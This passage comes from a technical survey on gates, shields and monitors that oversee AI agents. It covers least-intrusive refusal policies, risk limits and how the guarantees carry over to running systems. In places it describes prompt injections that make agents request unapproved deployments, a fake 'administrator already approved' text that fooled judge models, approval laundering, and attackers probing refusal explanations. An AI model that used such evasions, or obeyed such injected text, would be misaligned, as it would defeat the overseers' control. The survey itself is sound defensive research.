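Gu and Zhu describe the agent and its gate as a *replanning closed loop*. In each state, the agent proposes each action with a fixed probability. A round of the loop goes as follows:

1. The environment may move first, for example when a test result arrives. This costs nothing.
2. If it doesn't, the agent makes a proposal. If the gate admits it, the action takes place at a cost c, which the designer sets between 0 and 1.
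3. If the gate refuses it, the refusal costs 1 and the state stays the same. In the next round, the agent draws again from the same probabilities.

The loop stops at the first accepted ending, which may have its own cost c. A policy's intrusiveness is its expected total cost, which is the expected number of refusals when c = 0 and the expected number of model calls when c = 1. Gu and Zhu compare only policies that are safe and nonblocking, so a policy can't lower its cost by taking risks.

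### Two rooms

In Gu and Zhu's example, an agent has to reach a goal, either directly from its starting room or through a second room. Being in the second room is harmless, but from there the agent can cause a fault, which the overseer must never allow. In the starting room, the agent proposes entering the second room with probability a and otherwise proposes going straight to the goal. In the second room, it proposes the fault with probability b and otherwise proposes leaving for the goal.

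The most permissive policy refuses only the fault, so the agent's first call always succeeds. With probability a, that call leads to the second room. Each call there succeeds with probability 1 − b, so the agent needs 1/(1 − b) further calls on average. The expected number of model calls is

1 + a/(1 − b).

A stricter policy also keeps the agent out of the second room. Each call in the starting room then succeeds with probability 1 − a, and the expected number is

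1/(1 − a).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the most permissive policy takes 51 calls and the stricter one takes 2. As b approaches 1 with a fixed, the first number grows without limit while the second stays at 2. Gu and Zhu suggest that an injected instruction could push b this high by repeating a request for the forbidden action.

In any single state, the most permissive policy wastes no more calls than any other safe and nonblocking policy, because it refuses the least. A stricter policy can save calls only by keeping the agent away from states where the gate would often refuse its proposals. Here that saves calls exactly when b > a.

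The answer can change if the designer counts refusals instead of calls. The most permissive policy causes ab/(1 − b) refusals on average, and the stricter one causes a/(1 − a). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the stricter policy needs fewer calls (2 against 2.25) but causes more refusals (1 against 0.75). The two counts rank the policies differently because passing through the second room takes an extra call even when the gate refuses nothing.

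A limit on model calls caps how often the agent can retry, but the most permissive policy then leaves more tasks unfinished. If the agent may make N calls, it runs out before finishing the task with probability ab^(N−1) under the most permissive policy and a^N under the stricter one. With a = 0.5, b = 0.99 and a limit of 20 calls, this happens in about 41% of runs under the most permissive policy and about one in a million under the stricter one.

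### When should a gate refuse a safe action?

Let J(x) be the lowest expected cost of finishing from state x under any safe and nonblocking policy. Suppose that in state x the agent proposes an action that leads to state y and that the most permissive policy would admit. Admitting it costs c, with J(y) still to come. Refusing it costs 1, with J(x) still to come, because the agent hasn't moved. Gu and Zhu prove that a policy is least intrusive if it refuses such an action exactly when

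c + J(y) > 1 + J(x).

With c = 1, the gate blocks any action that leads to a state with a higher expected cost J. In the example, J is 2 in the starting room and 100 in the second room, so the gate blocks the agent from entering the second room.

The rule depends on J, which in turn depends on what the gate refuses in every state. The equations for J still have exactly one solution, and linear programming finds it in time polynomial in the number of states. The resulting policy is safe because the rule only removes actions from the most permissive policy. Gu and Zhu also show that, in their model, an overseer that remembers earlier rounds can't do better.

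If the two sides are equal, the rule admits the action. For example, reading a file leaves the state unchanged and takes as many model calls as a refusal, so a gate that refused all such reads would be no more intrusive, measured in model calls. Because the rule admits actions in a tie, it yields the most permissive of the least intrusive policies. This measure has a weakness, because it leaves out anything the agent learns from the file.

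Some overseers block harmless calls. *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026) describes one that can block a file-searching agent's action if the action repeats a failed assumption, such as a wrong file name. By Gu and Zhu's measure, such a block saves no calls unless it changes what the agent proposes next.

The designer also has to decide how large a penalty to give each way the task can end. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are to hand its task to a human, and the other half are to take a step that leaves it ten calls from finishing. If neither ending has a penalty, the least intrusive policy refuses the step, because the agent then hands over after two calls on average. If a handover has a penalty equal to ten calls, the policy allows both proposals.

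### Putting the security scan first

Gu and Zhu apply the rule to the two-phase version of their release agent, which can run the tests and the security scan in either order. Suppose an injected "deploy now" leads the agent to request a rollout after the tests but before the scan. The gate refuses every such request because no human has approved the release yet. No policy can avoid these refusals once the agent is in that state, but a policy that requires the scan first keeps the agent from reaching it.

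Let h be the probability that a proposal in this state is a premature request. Otherwise, the agent proposes the scan. In Gu and Zhu's model, 15% of its proposals in other states are invalid, and it divides the rest evenly among the available actions. So before either check has run, it proposes the tests and the scan with probability 0.425 each.

If the gate lets either check go first, the agent needs 1/0.85 proposals on average to start one. Half the time this is the tests, and the scan then takes 1/(1 − h) proposals. Otherwise it is the scan, and the tests then take 1/0.85. The expected total is

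1/0.85 + ½ · 1/(1 − h) + ½ · 1/0.85.

If the scan has to go first, the agent needs 1/0.425 proposals for the scan and 1/0.85 for the tests, a total of 3/0.85, or about 3.5. This is less than 1/(1 − h) exactly when h > 43/60, or about 72%.

Above this threshold, the least intrusive policy refuses the tests until the scan has run. Gu and Zhu implement it by adding one place to the net, which the scan fills and the tests empty. They compare the expected number of additional refusals that premature requests cause:

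| When the agent makes premature requests | Most permissive policy | Least intrusive policy |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 |
| after the tests, h = 0.9 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| after the tests, h = 0.98 | 24.4 | 1.2 |
| after whichever check runs first, h = 0.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

In the last row, fixing the order doesn't help because the agent makes premature requests whichever check it runs first.

In these figures, no ending carries a penalty, not even an aborted rollout. If the designer makes the penalty for an abort more than about 6.3 times the penalty for a refusal, the least intrusive policy also stops the agent from aborting a rollout during a freeze, so the agent has to wait until the freeze ends.

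### What if the estimate of the agent is wrong?

Unlike the most permissive policy, the threshold rule needs an estimate of what the agent will propose. A wrong estimate can't make the rule unsafe, because the rule admits only actions that the most permissive policy would admit. The agent also finishes with probability one despite a wrong estimate, provided every permitted action has a positive probability both in the estimate and in reality.

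But a wrong estimate can make the policy more intrusive than the one it replaces. In Gu and Zhu's example, the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, so the agent nearly always goes through the second room and rarely tries anything forbidden there. If the designer's estimate is a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, the rule closes the second room. The agent then needs 100 calls on average, compared with 2 under the most permissive policy. Gu and Zhu don't give a general bound on the number of extra calls, and leave that to future work.

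Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that logs of the agent working without a gate aren't enough to estimate the probabilities if blocking changes what the agent proposes next. Two agents can behave identically without a gate, but after a first block one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation.

Ray also ran a small agent on 389 tasks that contained attacks, with and without a gate. With one gate, 29 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, but 22 succeeded only when it was present. With a stricter gate, the counts were 34 and 5. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since two runs of the same agent can differ even under the same conditions. Still, an operator using the threshold rule should collect data with the gate in place.

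### What do agents do after a refusal?

The large gap in the two-room example comes from an agent that keeps drawing from the same probabilities. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent may instead adapt, repeat the refused call or abandon the task. For a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, these reactions give quite different results:

| Reaction to a refusal | Most permissive policy | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
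| draws again from the same probabilities | 51 calls | 2 calls |
| never repeats a refused call | 2.0 calls | 1.5 calls |
| repeats the refused call forever, or gives up | fails in 49.5% of runs | fails in 50% of runs |

An agent that never repeats a refused call loses at most one call in each room, so closing the second room saves little. In this example or any other, a stricter policy cannot improve the chances of finishing for an agent that gives up at its first refusal, because refusing a safe action ends the run and allowing it might let the agent finish.

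Most of the available measurements show agents adapting. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a verifier checked proposals from two small open models that handled flight bookings and retail orders for simulated customers. After a rejection, the agent saw the verifier's criticism and could revise its proposal. The verifier allowed three attempts per turn and then let the last proposal through, so it was not a safe overseer in the sense used here. Of the 2,414 series of consecutive rejections, over 95% ended after one rejection. Only 28 reached three, and in those the verifier gave the same reason each time.

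These counts allow a rough test of Gu and Zhu's assumption that the agent always draws from the same probabilities in the same kind of state. If it did, a second rejection would follow a first as often as a third follows a second. In fact, a second followed in fewer than 5% of cases and a third in at least 23%. The agents probably adapted in most cases and got stuck in a few, although a mixture of easy and hard states could produce the same pattern.

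An agent can get a proposal past the verifier and still fail the task. Agents succeeded in 18.7% of the episodes that had rejections but no tool errors, compared with 21.3% of those that had neither. Most failures therefore seem to come from the models' limited ability rather than from the rejections.

Some agents repeat calls that have failed. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) measured how often agents repeated a call with identical arguments. Google's Gemini-3-Flash did so in 30–45% of instances of two question-answering tasks when it planned one step at a time, often after a call had failed or returned nothing. A longer planning horizon reduced this to 1.9% on one task and 5.9% on the other. These were ordinary failures, so an agent may behave differently after an explicit refusal.

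Whether agents give up depends on the model and on how the refusal reaches them. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested six agents on unanswerable questions, using a search tool that could refuse. For three of them, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the refusal raised the average share of questions they declined to answer from 24.4% to 83.7%. For Anthropic's larger models Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, that share rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%.

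In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), the refusal was an unenforced notice on a server, telling agents to stay out. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stopped when it saw the notice, even when it had been told in its instructions that the server's owner had authorised the work.

Coding agents rarely give up when they run into ordinary technical restrictions. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents with limited network access, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. The agents were not told about the restrictions and saw only system errors. On the 82 tasks known to be solvable under these restrictions, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%.

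The agents often looked for another way to do the task, which made runs more expensive. When Davidovich and colleagues compared successful runs by the same agent on the same task, the restricted runs used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). In two tasks they studied more closely, the median cost per run roughly tripled, almost entirely because the agent took a longer route. Gu and Zhu's measure counts the refusal itself as one unit. It counts the longer route only if the model includes the extra steps, and the model would then need to predict that a refusal leads the agent to take them.

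The number of attempts also depended on what the system refused. Runs with blocked network connections averaged 10.5 such denials, compared with 1.4 for runs with denials of administrator rights. A single retry probability for the whole agent would miss this difference, so an operator would have to estimate a separate one for each kind of action.

### Limiting retries

A gate can limit how often an agent may retry instead of predicting how it will retry. The gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) allows a set number of retries, then blocks the call permanently and alerts a human.

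Claude Code's auto mode has a similar limit. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, the mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user has to approve each action. Until then, according to Anthropic, a classifier checks each action before it runs, in place of a human. The classifier can make mistakes, so it doesn't guarantee safety. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on several plans would use the mode from 14 August 2026.

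The limit of three makes the two-room example less extreme, but the stricter policy still does better. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.99, an agent that draws from fixed probabilities is refused three times in a row in about 49% of runs under the most permissive policy and in 12.5% under the stricter one. Closing the second room would therefore save the human many interruptions.

How much this matters depends on how often the gate blocks an action. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts from one customer's team since mid-May 2026 included a denial.

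### Should the gate explain its refusals?

Gu and Zhu's loop also assumes that the agent doesn't know which actions the gate currently permits. An agent with a list of permitted actions could choose from it, so its proposals would depend on the policy. In the two-room example, an agent that chose from the list would reach the goal in at most two calls under the most permissive policy, so the overseer would have little reason to close the second room.

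Many gates give the agent some feedback when they block an action. The gate in *OSGuard* (2026), which checks the actions of agents that operate a computer, returns a brief explanation, and the agent then proposes a revised action from the same state. Claude Code's auto mode has also explained its denials since September 2026, and it no longer retries the declined action.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) measured how explaining a refusal affects retries. It tested five Qwen models on simulated customer service, with a gate that either just refused a call or also named the violated rule and gave a hint. A model with two billion parameters made about 1.9 attempts per denied action when the gate just refused, and about 1.4 when it also explained. Across all five models, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 without explanations to 719 with them.

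The share of denied actions that the agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Even a perfect agent would have a low share, because the rules prohibited some of these actions outright.

Sankar and colleagues also looked for corrections that the gate itself could suggest. They replayed 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. For 88 of them, a program found a similar call and proved that the rules allowed it, typically within 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these suggestions, so the effect on retries is unknown.

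Explanations can also help an attacker. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a design in which the model makes its whole plan before the gate checks it. If a step fails, the model learns that it failed but not why. This is meant to prevent a hijacked model from finding the policy's limits by rephrasing refused commands. Gu and Zhu add that an attacker can learn protected information from a refusal and leak it through a later call that the gate permits.

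They suggest that the gate could show the agent which actions the workflow makes available, without revealing which ones the overseer would refuse. The agent's proposals would still not depend on the policy, so the threshold rule would remain valid. The release agent would see that a rollout isn't available before approval, which might keep it from requesting one too early if it isn't under an attacker's control.

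### What if the overseer doesn't see the full state?

Gu and Zhu leave partial observation to future work. Replacing each state in the rule with an information state is enough for safety, but not for minimizing expected cost, which also depends on how likely each possible state is. Two logs may leave the same set of possible states with different probabilities, and the decision with the lowest expected cost may then differ.

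If the overseer can block events it doesn't see, there may also be no single most permissive policy to start from. In the secrets example with only connections logged, policy A allows reads and policy B allows a connection followed by a read. The threshold rule only removes actions, so an operator who starts from A can never reach B, even if the agent nearly always tries to connect first, which A always blocks. To find the least intrusive policy, the operator would have to consider every maximal policy, and there may be infinitely many.

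Memory can also become useful. Gu and Zhu's overseer gains nothing from remembering earlier rounds because the current state already contains everything relevant. Ray calculated exact costs for a small model with two steps and retries, in which the gate sees only an uncertain score for each proposal and may allow harm in up to 5% of episodes. The best policy with full memory had an expected cost of 0.551, compared with 0.863 for the best policy that used only the current score and step number, and 1.137 for the best policy with a fixed threshold.

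## How much freedom does accepting a small risk buy?

A safe policy, as defined so far, rules out every forbidden sequence. An operator could instead accept rare harm. Suppose the coding agent's overseer logs neither reads nor connections. To be safe, it must block either the file or the network, so the agent loses all the work that needs both. Now suppose that an agent with both permissions would read the secrets and then connect in 1% of sessions. If the operator accepts this risk, the overseer can allow both events, and the agent can do all its harmless work.

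But a 1% risk per session adds up. Over 1,000 independent sessions, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99996, and the expected number of leaks is ten. To keep that probability below 5%, the operator would need to limit the risk to about one in 19,500 per session.

The overseer can lower the risk by randomising. If it allows both events in a random 10% of sessions and follows a safe policy in the rest, the risk falls to 0.1% per session, but the agent gets its full freedom only in that 10%.

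### No harm or rare harm?

The case for ruling out harm entirely is strongest when there may be an attacker. The 1% figure applies to an agent that nobody is manipulating. An attacker who plants the right instruction might make the agent leak the secrets in nearly every session that allows it. Gu and Zhu draw a related contrast between their guarantee and a limit on expected risk, since their guarantee holds for every sequence of proposals, however unlikely. It also doesn't require probability estimates, which are hard to get for rare events. And some harms, such as leaking a master key, are unacceptable even once.

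The case for accepting rare harm is that ruling it out can leave an agent almost no freedom. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, call an overseer that removes unsafe actions a *shield*. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that a classical shield may block most actions, because it blocks every action that might later lead to a bad state, however small the probability.

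The release agent with a one-phase rollout shows how large this cost can be. No safe overseer ever lets it deploy, because an incident may freeze releases while a rollout is under way. For the two-phase version, Gu and Zhu assume that rollouts complete at a rate of 1, incidents occur at a rate of 0.02 and freezes end at a rate of 0.2. Let p be the probability that a one-phase rollout with these rates goes live during a freeze, if nobody aborts it. An incident comes before completion with probability 1/51. The rollout then completes before the thaw with probability 5/6, and otherwise it is back where it started. So

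p = (1/51)(5/6 + p/6),

which gives p = 1/61. The absolute rule prevents one bad release by giving up 60 good ones. That may be right for a hospital's drug pumps, but it is hard to justify for a website that can be repaired in an hour.

### A risk limit has no most permissive policy

Under full observation, a most permissive policy exists whenever any safe policy exists. This is no longer true with a risk limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves that no shield for probabilistic safety is both safe and maximally permissive.

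A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose each session is a job for customer X or customer Y, with equal probability, and the overseer sees which. In either job the agent can take a shortcut that causes harm 2% of the time. The operator accepts a risk of 1% per session. Allowing the shortcut for both customers exceeds that limit, with a risk of 2%. Allowing it for only one of them, either X or Y, gives a risk of ½ · 2% = 1%. The overseer could also allow the shortcut in a random fraction of each customer's jobs. Any two fractions that add up to 1, such as ½ and ½, give a risk of 1%, so there are infinitely many ways to use up the limit.

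The union argument fails here even though the overseer sees everything. An absolute rule applies to each sequence separately, so allowing a harmless sequence in one session never requires the overseer to forbid a sequence in another. But a risk limit covers all sessions together, so any risk the overseer allows in one session is no longer available to the others. Better logs can't remove this conflict, so someone has to decide how to divide the allowed risk among the sessions.

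### Putting a price on each blocked action

One way to decide which actions to allow is to assign each action a penalty for being blocked, then find the policy with the lowest total penalty that still meets the safety requirement. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) developed this approach in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* for systems in which actions have random outcomes and the environment may be hostile. Each policy specifies which actions are allowed in each state. A policy is acceptable if the requirement holds whichever allowed actions the agent takes and whatever the environment does. The requirement may be a limit on a probability, such as completing a task with probability at least 0.9999, or on an expected cost.

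A *static* penalty is the sum of the weights assigned to blocked actions over all states. A *dynamic* penalty is the worst-case expected total of these weights along a run, so blocking an action in a state that the agent rarely visits adds little to the total.

In an example by Dräger and colleagues, a robot must reach its goal in at most five moves on average, and another robot may get in its way. The fastest route takes an average of 3.5 moves. The overseer can allow both possible first moves and needs to block only one later move, for a static penalty of 1. If the limit is raised to 16 moves, the overseer doesn't have to block anything. A policy that randomises over sets of permissions meets the original limit of five with a penalty of 0.7.

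The case studies suggest that the penalty grows as the safety requirement gets stricter. In one, households that share a local electricity grid are supposed to wait a random time before using power. The lowest penalty was 52 when the overseer had to keep the probability that a user ignores this rule below 10%, and 186 when the limit was 1%. In another, an investor trades in a market that can temporarily ban trading. The overseer could guarantee 90% of the maximum expected profit by requiring the investor to buy shares immediately and leaving every later choice free.

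Finding the best policy is NP-hard, even though the overseer knows the full state. Dräger and colleagues prove this by reduction from the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items within a weight limit. An operator with many customers like X and Y faces much the same problem, where each shortcut is an item and its risk is the weight. Dräger and colleagues' solver handled models of up to about 97,000 states, although one with 21,593 states took 209 seconds.

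There may be no optimal randomised policy. Suppose an agent can stay or leave at each step, and must eventually leave. If the overseer blocks staying with a small positive probability ε at each step, the agent eventually leaves with probability one. The static penalty is ε, so a smaller positive ε is always better, but with ε = 0 the agent might stay forever.

### Limiting the risk of each action

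Many probabilistic shields avoid this optimisation by checking one action at a time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced these shields and tested them on the arcade game PAC-MAN and on service robots. The agents needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes with a shield than without one.

In the version that *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes, the shield computes v, the highest probability of avoiding harm for the next k steps from the current state. It allows an action if the agent could still avoid harm with probability at least λv after taking it. There is always at least one allowed action. With λ = 0.9 and v = 0.99, an action must leave the agent with at least a 0.891 probability of avoiding harm. If v is only 0.5, a probability of 0.45 is enough. Because the threshold falls with v, λ puts no fixed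 limit on the risk.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed threshold instead. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows any action whose safety is within a margin κ of the safest available action's.

Both checks assume that the agent will be as careful as possible after the action, but it may take another permitted risk instead. An agent that takes 100 actions, each with a 1% risk of harm, has about a 63% chance of causing harm. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes a gate for language-model agents that similarly limits the risk of each action, but not the total risk of a session. The gate is maximally permissive, meaning that it admits every action that satisfies the declared rules and the risk limit, but this follows almost directly from the definition.

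*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the risk of the whole run, with a stated confidence, even if the true probabilities are unknown. Its shield restricts the agent's probability of choosing each action, which suits a learning agent whose designer controls those probabilities. A gate in front of a language model can't set the probabilities of the model's proposals, though it can randomise its own refusals.

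### Shields that see only part

When the log is incomplete, a shield must base its decisions on information states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) constructs shields that allow an action only if, from every information state that may follow, the agent can still avoid harm with certainty and reach its goal with probability one. Constructing them therefore requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

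Carr and colleagues tested these shields in six grid worlds where agents had to avoid traps or moving robots they could see only partly. The table gives the average number of episodes with a violation across the six worlds for one learning algorithm, with 5,000 training episodes in each world.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
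| always on | 0 | 0 |
| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The last row shows a way of accepting a small risk by applying the shield with decreasing probability, so the agent learns to act without it. Carr and colleagues suggest this for shields that are too strict, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical.

Ruling out harm entirely barely reduced performance in these tests, and often improved it. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. In another world, where the agent had to evade a faster robot, the shield blocked moves that would very rarely have led to a collision. This hardly affected performance, because the agent could usually take an equally good move or scan the grid to find the robot. An agent that can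 easily get the missing information doesn't need to take the risk, but the coding agent has no easy way to get it unless someone adds a log.

### Stopping an agent when harm becomes likely

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies risk thresholds to language-model agents. Its monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it estimates how likely each combination is to follow another. While the agent works, the monitor computes the probability that the rest of the run will be safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold θ. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. An agent that receives a warning is still free to continue, so only a monitor that stops the agent is an overseer in the sense used here.

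They tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Accepting a little more risk increases task completion most at the strictest setting. Lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 3.8 percentage points of completed tasks for each additional point of unsafe runs. This ratio falls to 1.3 for the next step, 1.0 for the one after that, and 0.9 for removing the monitor altogether. The kind of intervention also matters, since warnings allowed about as many completed tasks as stopping at θ = 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs.

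Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving simulator, whose driving software is not a language model. At θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms in safe scenarios and warned of all seven violations, though in one case only a hundredth of a second ahead. The false alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

The estimated probabilities are rough because Wang and colleagues used 30 recorded runs per task or scenario. They calculate that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimates are within 0.1 of the true values. An error of 0.1 would still be as large as the risk that θ = 0.9 is meant to allow.

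### The best gate for a given risk

Ray asks how few harmless proposals a gate can block while keeping the expected risk per episode below a limit δ. The theory assigns a penalty to each blocked harmless proposal. The gate may remember everything it has seen and may randomise. F(δ) is the lowest expected penalty that any such gate can achieve.

For a known finite model, Ray proves that F never rises as δ grows and that the curve is convex, so each further unit of risk lowers F by at most as much as the one before. The household results above have the same shape, although those thresholds need not be optimal. For the coding agent that logs nothing, freedom grows in proportion to risk, which is the borderline case of convexity.

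The optimal gate is also simple. At the start of each episode, it randomly picks one of at most two deterministic policies. The coding agent's overseer does this when it allows both events in 10% of sessions. Such a gate meets its risk limit only on average. If an attacker could make the agent leak whenever both events are allowed, the risk would be 10% per session instead of 0.1%.

For a single proposal, let p be the probability that it is a violation, w the cost of blocking it if it is harmless, and λ the price of harm that follows from the limit δ. If blocking doesn't affect what happens later, the gate should block when

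λp ≥ w(1 − p).

If harm is 99 times as bad as a needless block, and blocking doesn't affect what happens later, the gate should block any proposal that is at least 1% likely to be a violation. If blocking does affect what happens later, for example because the agent tries again, the gate should block when λp − w(1 − p) is at least Γ. Here p is the probability of a violation, λ is the loss from harm, w is the loss from a needless block, and Γ is the expected future loss after a block minus the expected future loss after allowing the proposal. The gate should therefore block less readily if the agent is likely to respond with something worse.

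An operator without such a model can instead calibrate a judge, a language model that scores how likely a proposal is to break a rule. The operator collects known violations and sets the blocking threshold so that the judge would miss only an acceptably small share of them. The guarantee holds for any judge, provided that later violations are like those in the sample, but the threshold may block everything.

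This happened when Ray calibrated 23 judges on 97 harmless instructions and 35 attackers' instructions. With a limit of 5% on missed violations, every judge had to block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which leaves only 17 or 18 violations. The standard method needs at least 19 to certify 5%, however good the judge, and 999 to certify 0.1%. With a limit of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

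Calibration also fails if an attacker can influence what the judge reads. Ray added a short text claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. The share of missed violations then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges.

Finally, Ray ran a small agent on 949 tasks that contained attacks:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
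| none | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The lenient gate hindered the agent little, but its apparent effect on attacks may be due to chance. The strict gate clearly helped against attacks, but four still succeeded even though it blocked most calls.

### A classifier against a gate that keeps count

An overseer that can track the relevant facts may be able to rule out harm while restricting the agent very little. Gu and Zhu simulated their release agent with a gate that checks for an unused approval, and compared the gate with a classifier that tries to recognise malicious requests. The agent was a script, not a language model. It normally proposed the correct next step, but 15% of the time it jumped two steps ahead, and an injected instruction made it request a rollout immediately with a probability between 0 and 0.5. They ran 10,000 episodes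 for each setting.

The classifier missed either 10% or 30% of the injected requests and never blocked a harmless one. Even without an attack, about 15% of episodes ended in a deployment that no human had approved. The script sometimes requested a rollout when it should have requested a review, and the classifier allowed it because the request was not malicious. More injections led to more unauthorised deployments.

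With the gate there were none, whatever the probability of an injection, and the script finished every task. Besides the injected proposals, the gate refused about 1.5 harmless ones per episode because they came too early. A language model might have given up after some of these refusals, but the script always went on to the next step.

The classifier did badly without an attack because it didn't check for an approval. A classifier with access to the approval record could avoid those errors, so the result doesn't show that accepting a small risk is a mistake in general. But there is little reason to accept any risk for this rule, since the gate can check whether there is an approval. The coding agent's overseer has no comparable record of reads, so being equally strict would take away much of the agent's freedom.

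An operator can therefore enforce some limits strictly and relax others. The monitor in *RATION* (2026) blocks any call that violates an explicit rule or uses a tool that isn't on the permitted list. If a call's only problem is that it would take the agent past a threshold for unusual behaviour, the monitor holds the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the threshold by 50% to avoid repeated interruptions. After six interventions the threshold is more than eleven times its original value, so only the explicit rules firmly limit what the agent can do.

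## When does a guarantee proved on a model hold for the running agent?

All the theorems so far are about a model, while the running system includes every file, credential and message that the agent can reach. A proof about the model applies to the running system only if the model corresponds to that system.

### Four assumptions

Gu and Zhu link each real state to the model state that describes it. They prove that a policy that is safe in the model also keeps the running system safe under four assumptions. The fourth has two parts, one for the agent's actions and one for outside events. For each assumption, they describe how safety can fail without it:

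| Assumption | How safety can fail without it |
|---|---|
| The model starts in the right state | The model starts with an approval that no human gave |
| Each real step matches a step of the model | The gate mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes the staging copy |
| The model forbids every state that describes an unsafe real one | The designer forgets to forbid the states in which a credential has leaked |
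| No action bypasses the gate | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell |
| No outside event bypasses the gate | An incident freezes releases, but the gate never learns of it and admits a release |

The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. The model's state matches the system's state at the start, and each step preserves the match. Internal steps, such as the agent's reasoning, leave the model's state unchanged. A safe policy keeps the model out of forbidden states, so the real state is never unsafe.

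Whoever writes the model is responsible for the starting state and the list of forbidden states. A sandbox and a credential broker can stop the agent from bypassing the gate. The interface, the code that translates a proposed call into an event of the model, has to match each step. Gu and Zhu consider this matching the most error-prone part in practice. The same shell command can delete a test file or a customer's data, depending on the directory it runs in.

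A sandbox can't ensure that the gate detects outside events. The gate has direct access to the results of calls it executes, and to human approvals if they take effect only through the gate. For any other event, it needs a report before it admits the next action. If the gate receives a report of an event that is impossible in the model, it stops admitting calls and alerts a human. This catches some modelling errors, but not a missing report. It also doesn't catch a late report of an incident, because the model allows incidents at any time.

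The theorem transfers only safety. Every real step must have a match in the model, but the model may also contain steps that never happen in reality. These extra steps can't make the gate unsafe, though they can make it stricter than necessary. They can also make the guarantee that the agent can always finish fail in reality. For example, in the model of the release agent, a freeze can always end. If nobody lifts a real freeze, a staged release waits forever, even though the policy is nonblocking in the model.

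### What the guarantee omits

Even if all four assumptions hold, Gu and Zhu's guarantee covers only which consequential actions happen, in what order and how often, not the content of an admitted call. The release agent could deploy a patch with a backdoor once the tests have passed and a human has approved it. An agent with permission to send email could write to a recipient chosen by an attacker, or put a secret in the message. Gu and Zhu leave such cases to a separate validator, which they don't analyse, and to checks in the workflow such as human review.

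Human review can fail too. Gu and Zhu call it "approval laundering" when a human approves something malicious. Their gate can tie an approval to a cryptographic hash of the approved file, so an attacker can't get one file approved and deploy another. The hash doesn't help if the approved file is malicious.

A designer could try to extend the guarantee by forbidding every state in which a release with a backdoor is live. The model would then need separate events for deploying a clean patch and deploying a malicious one, and the interface would have to tell which one the agent was proposing. If it couldn't, a safe gate would have to refuse both.

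### Which rules can blocking enforce?

Even a gate with a perfect interface can't enforce some requirements. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that a run breaks at a definite step and can't repair afterwards. Because the monitor can't predict what the program will do next, and the program may stop at any moment, the monitor can't allow a sequence that is unacceptable so far and rely on a later step to correct it.

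In Schneider's example of an online seller, a monitor can block every action except serving a customer who has paid, but it can't make the seller provide the service, because the seller may stop. The same limit applies to the monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* when a contract requires the agent to eventually respond to a trigger. As long as the session continues, a response may still come, so the monitor has no reason to block anything. It can record a failure only when the session ends. If ending the session were a call that the gate could refuse, the gate could enforce "don't end the session before responding", but the agent might then continue forever without responding.

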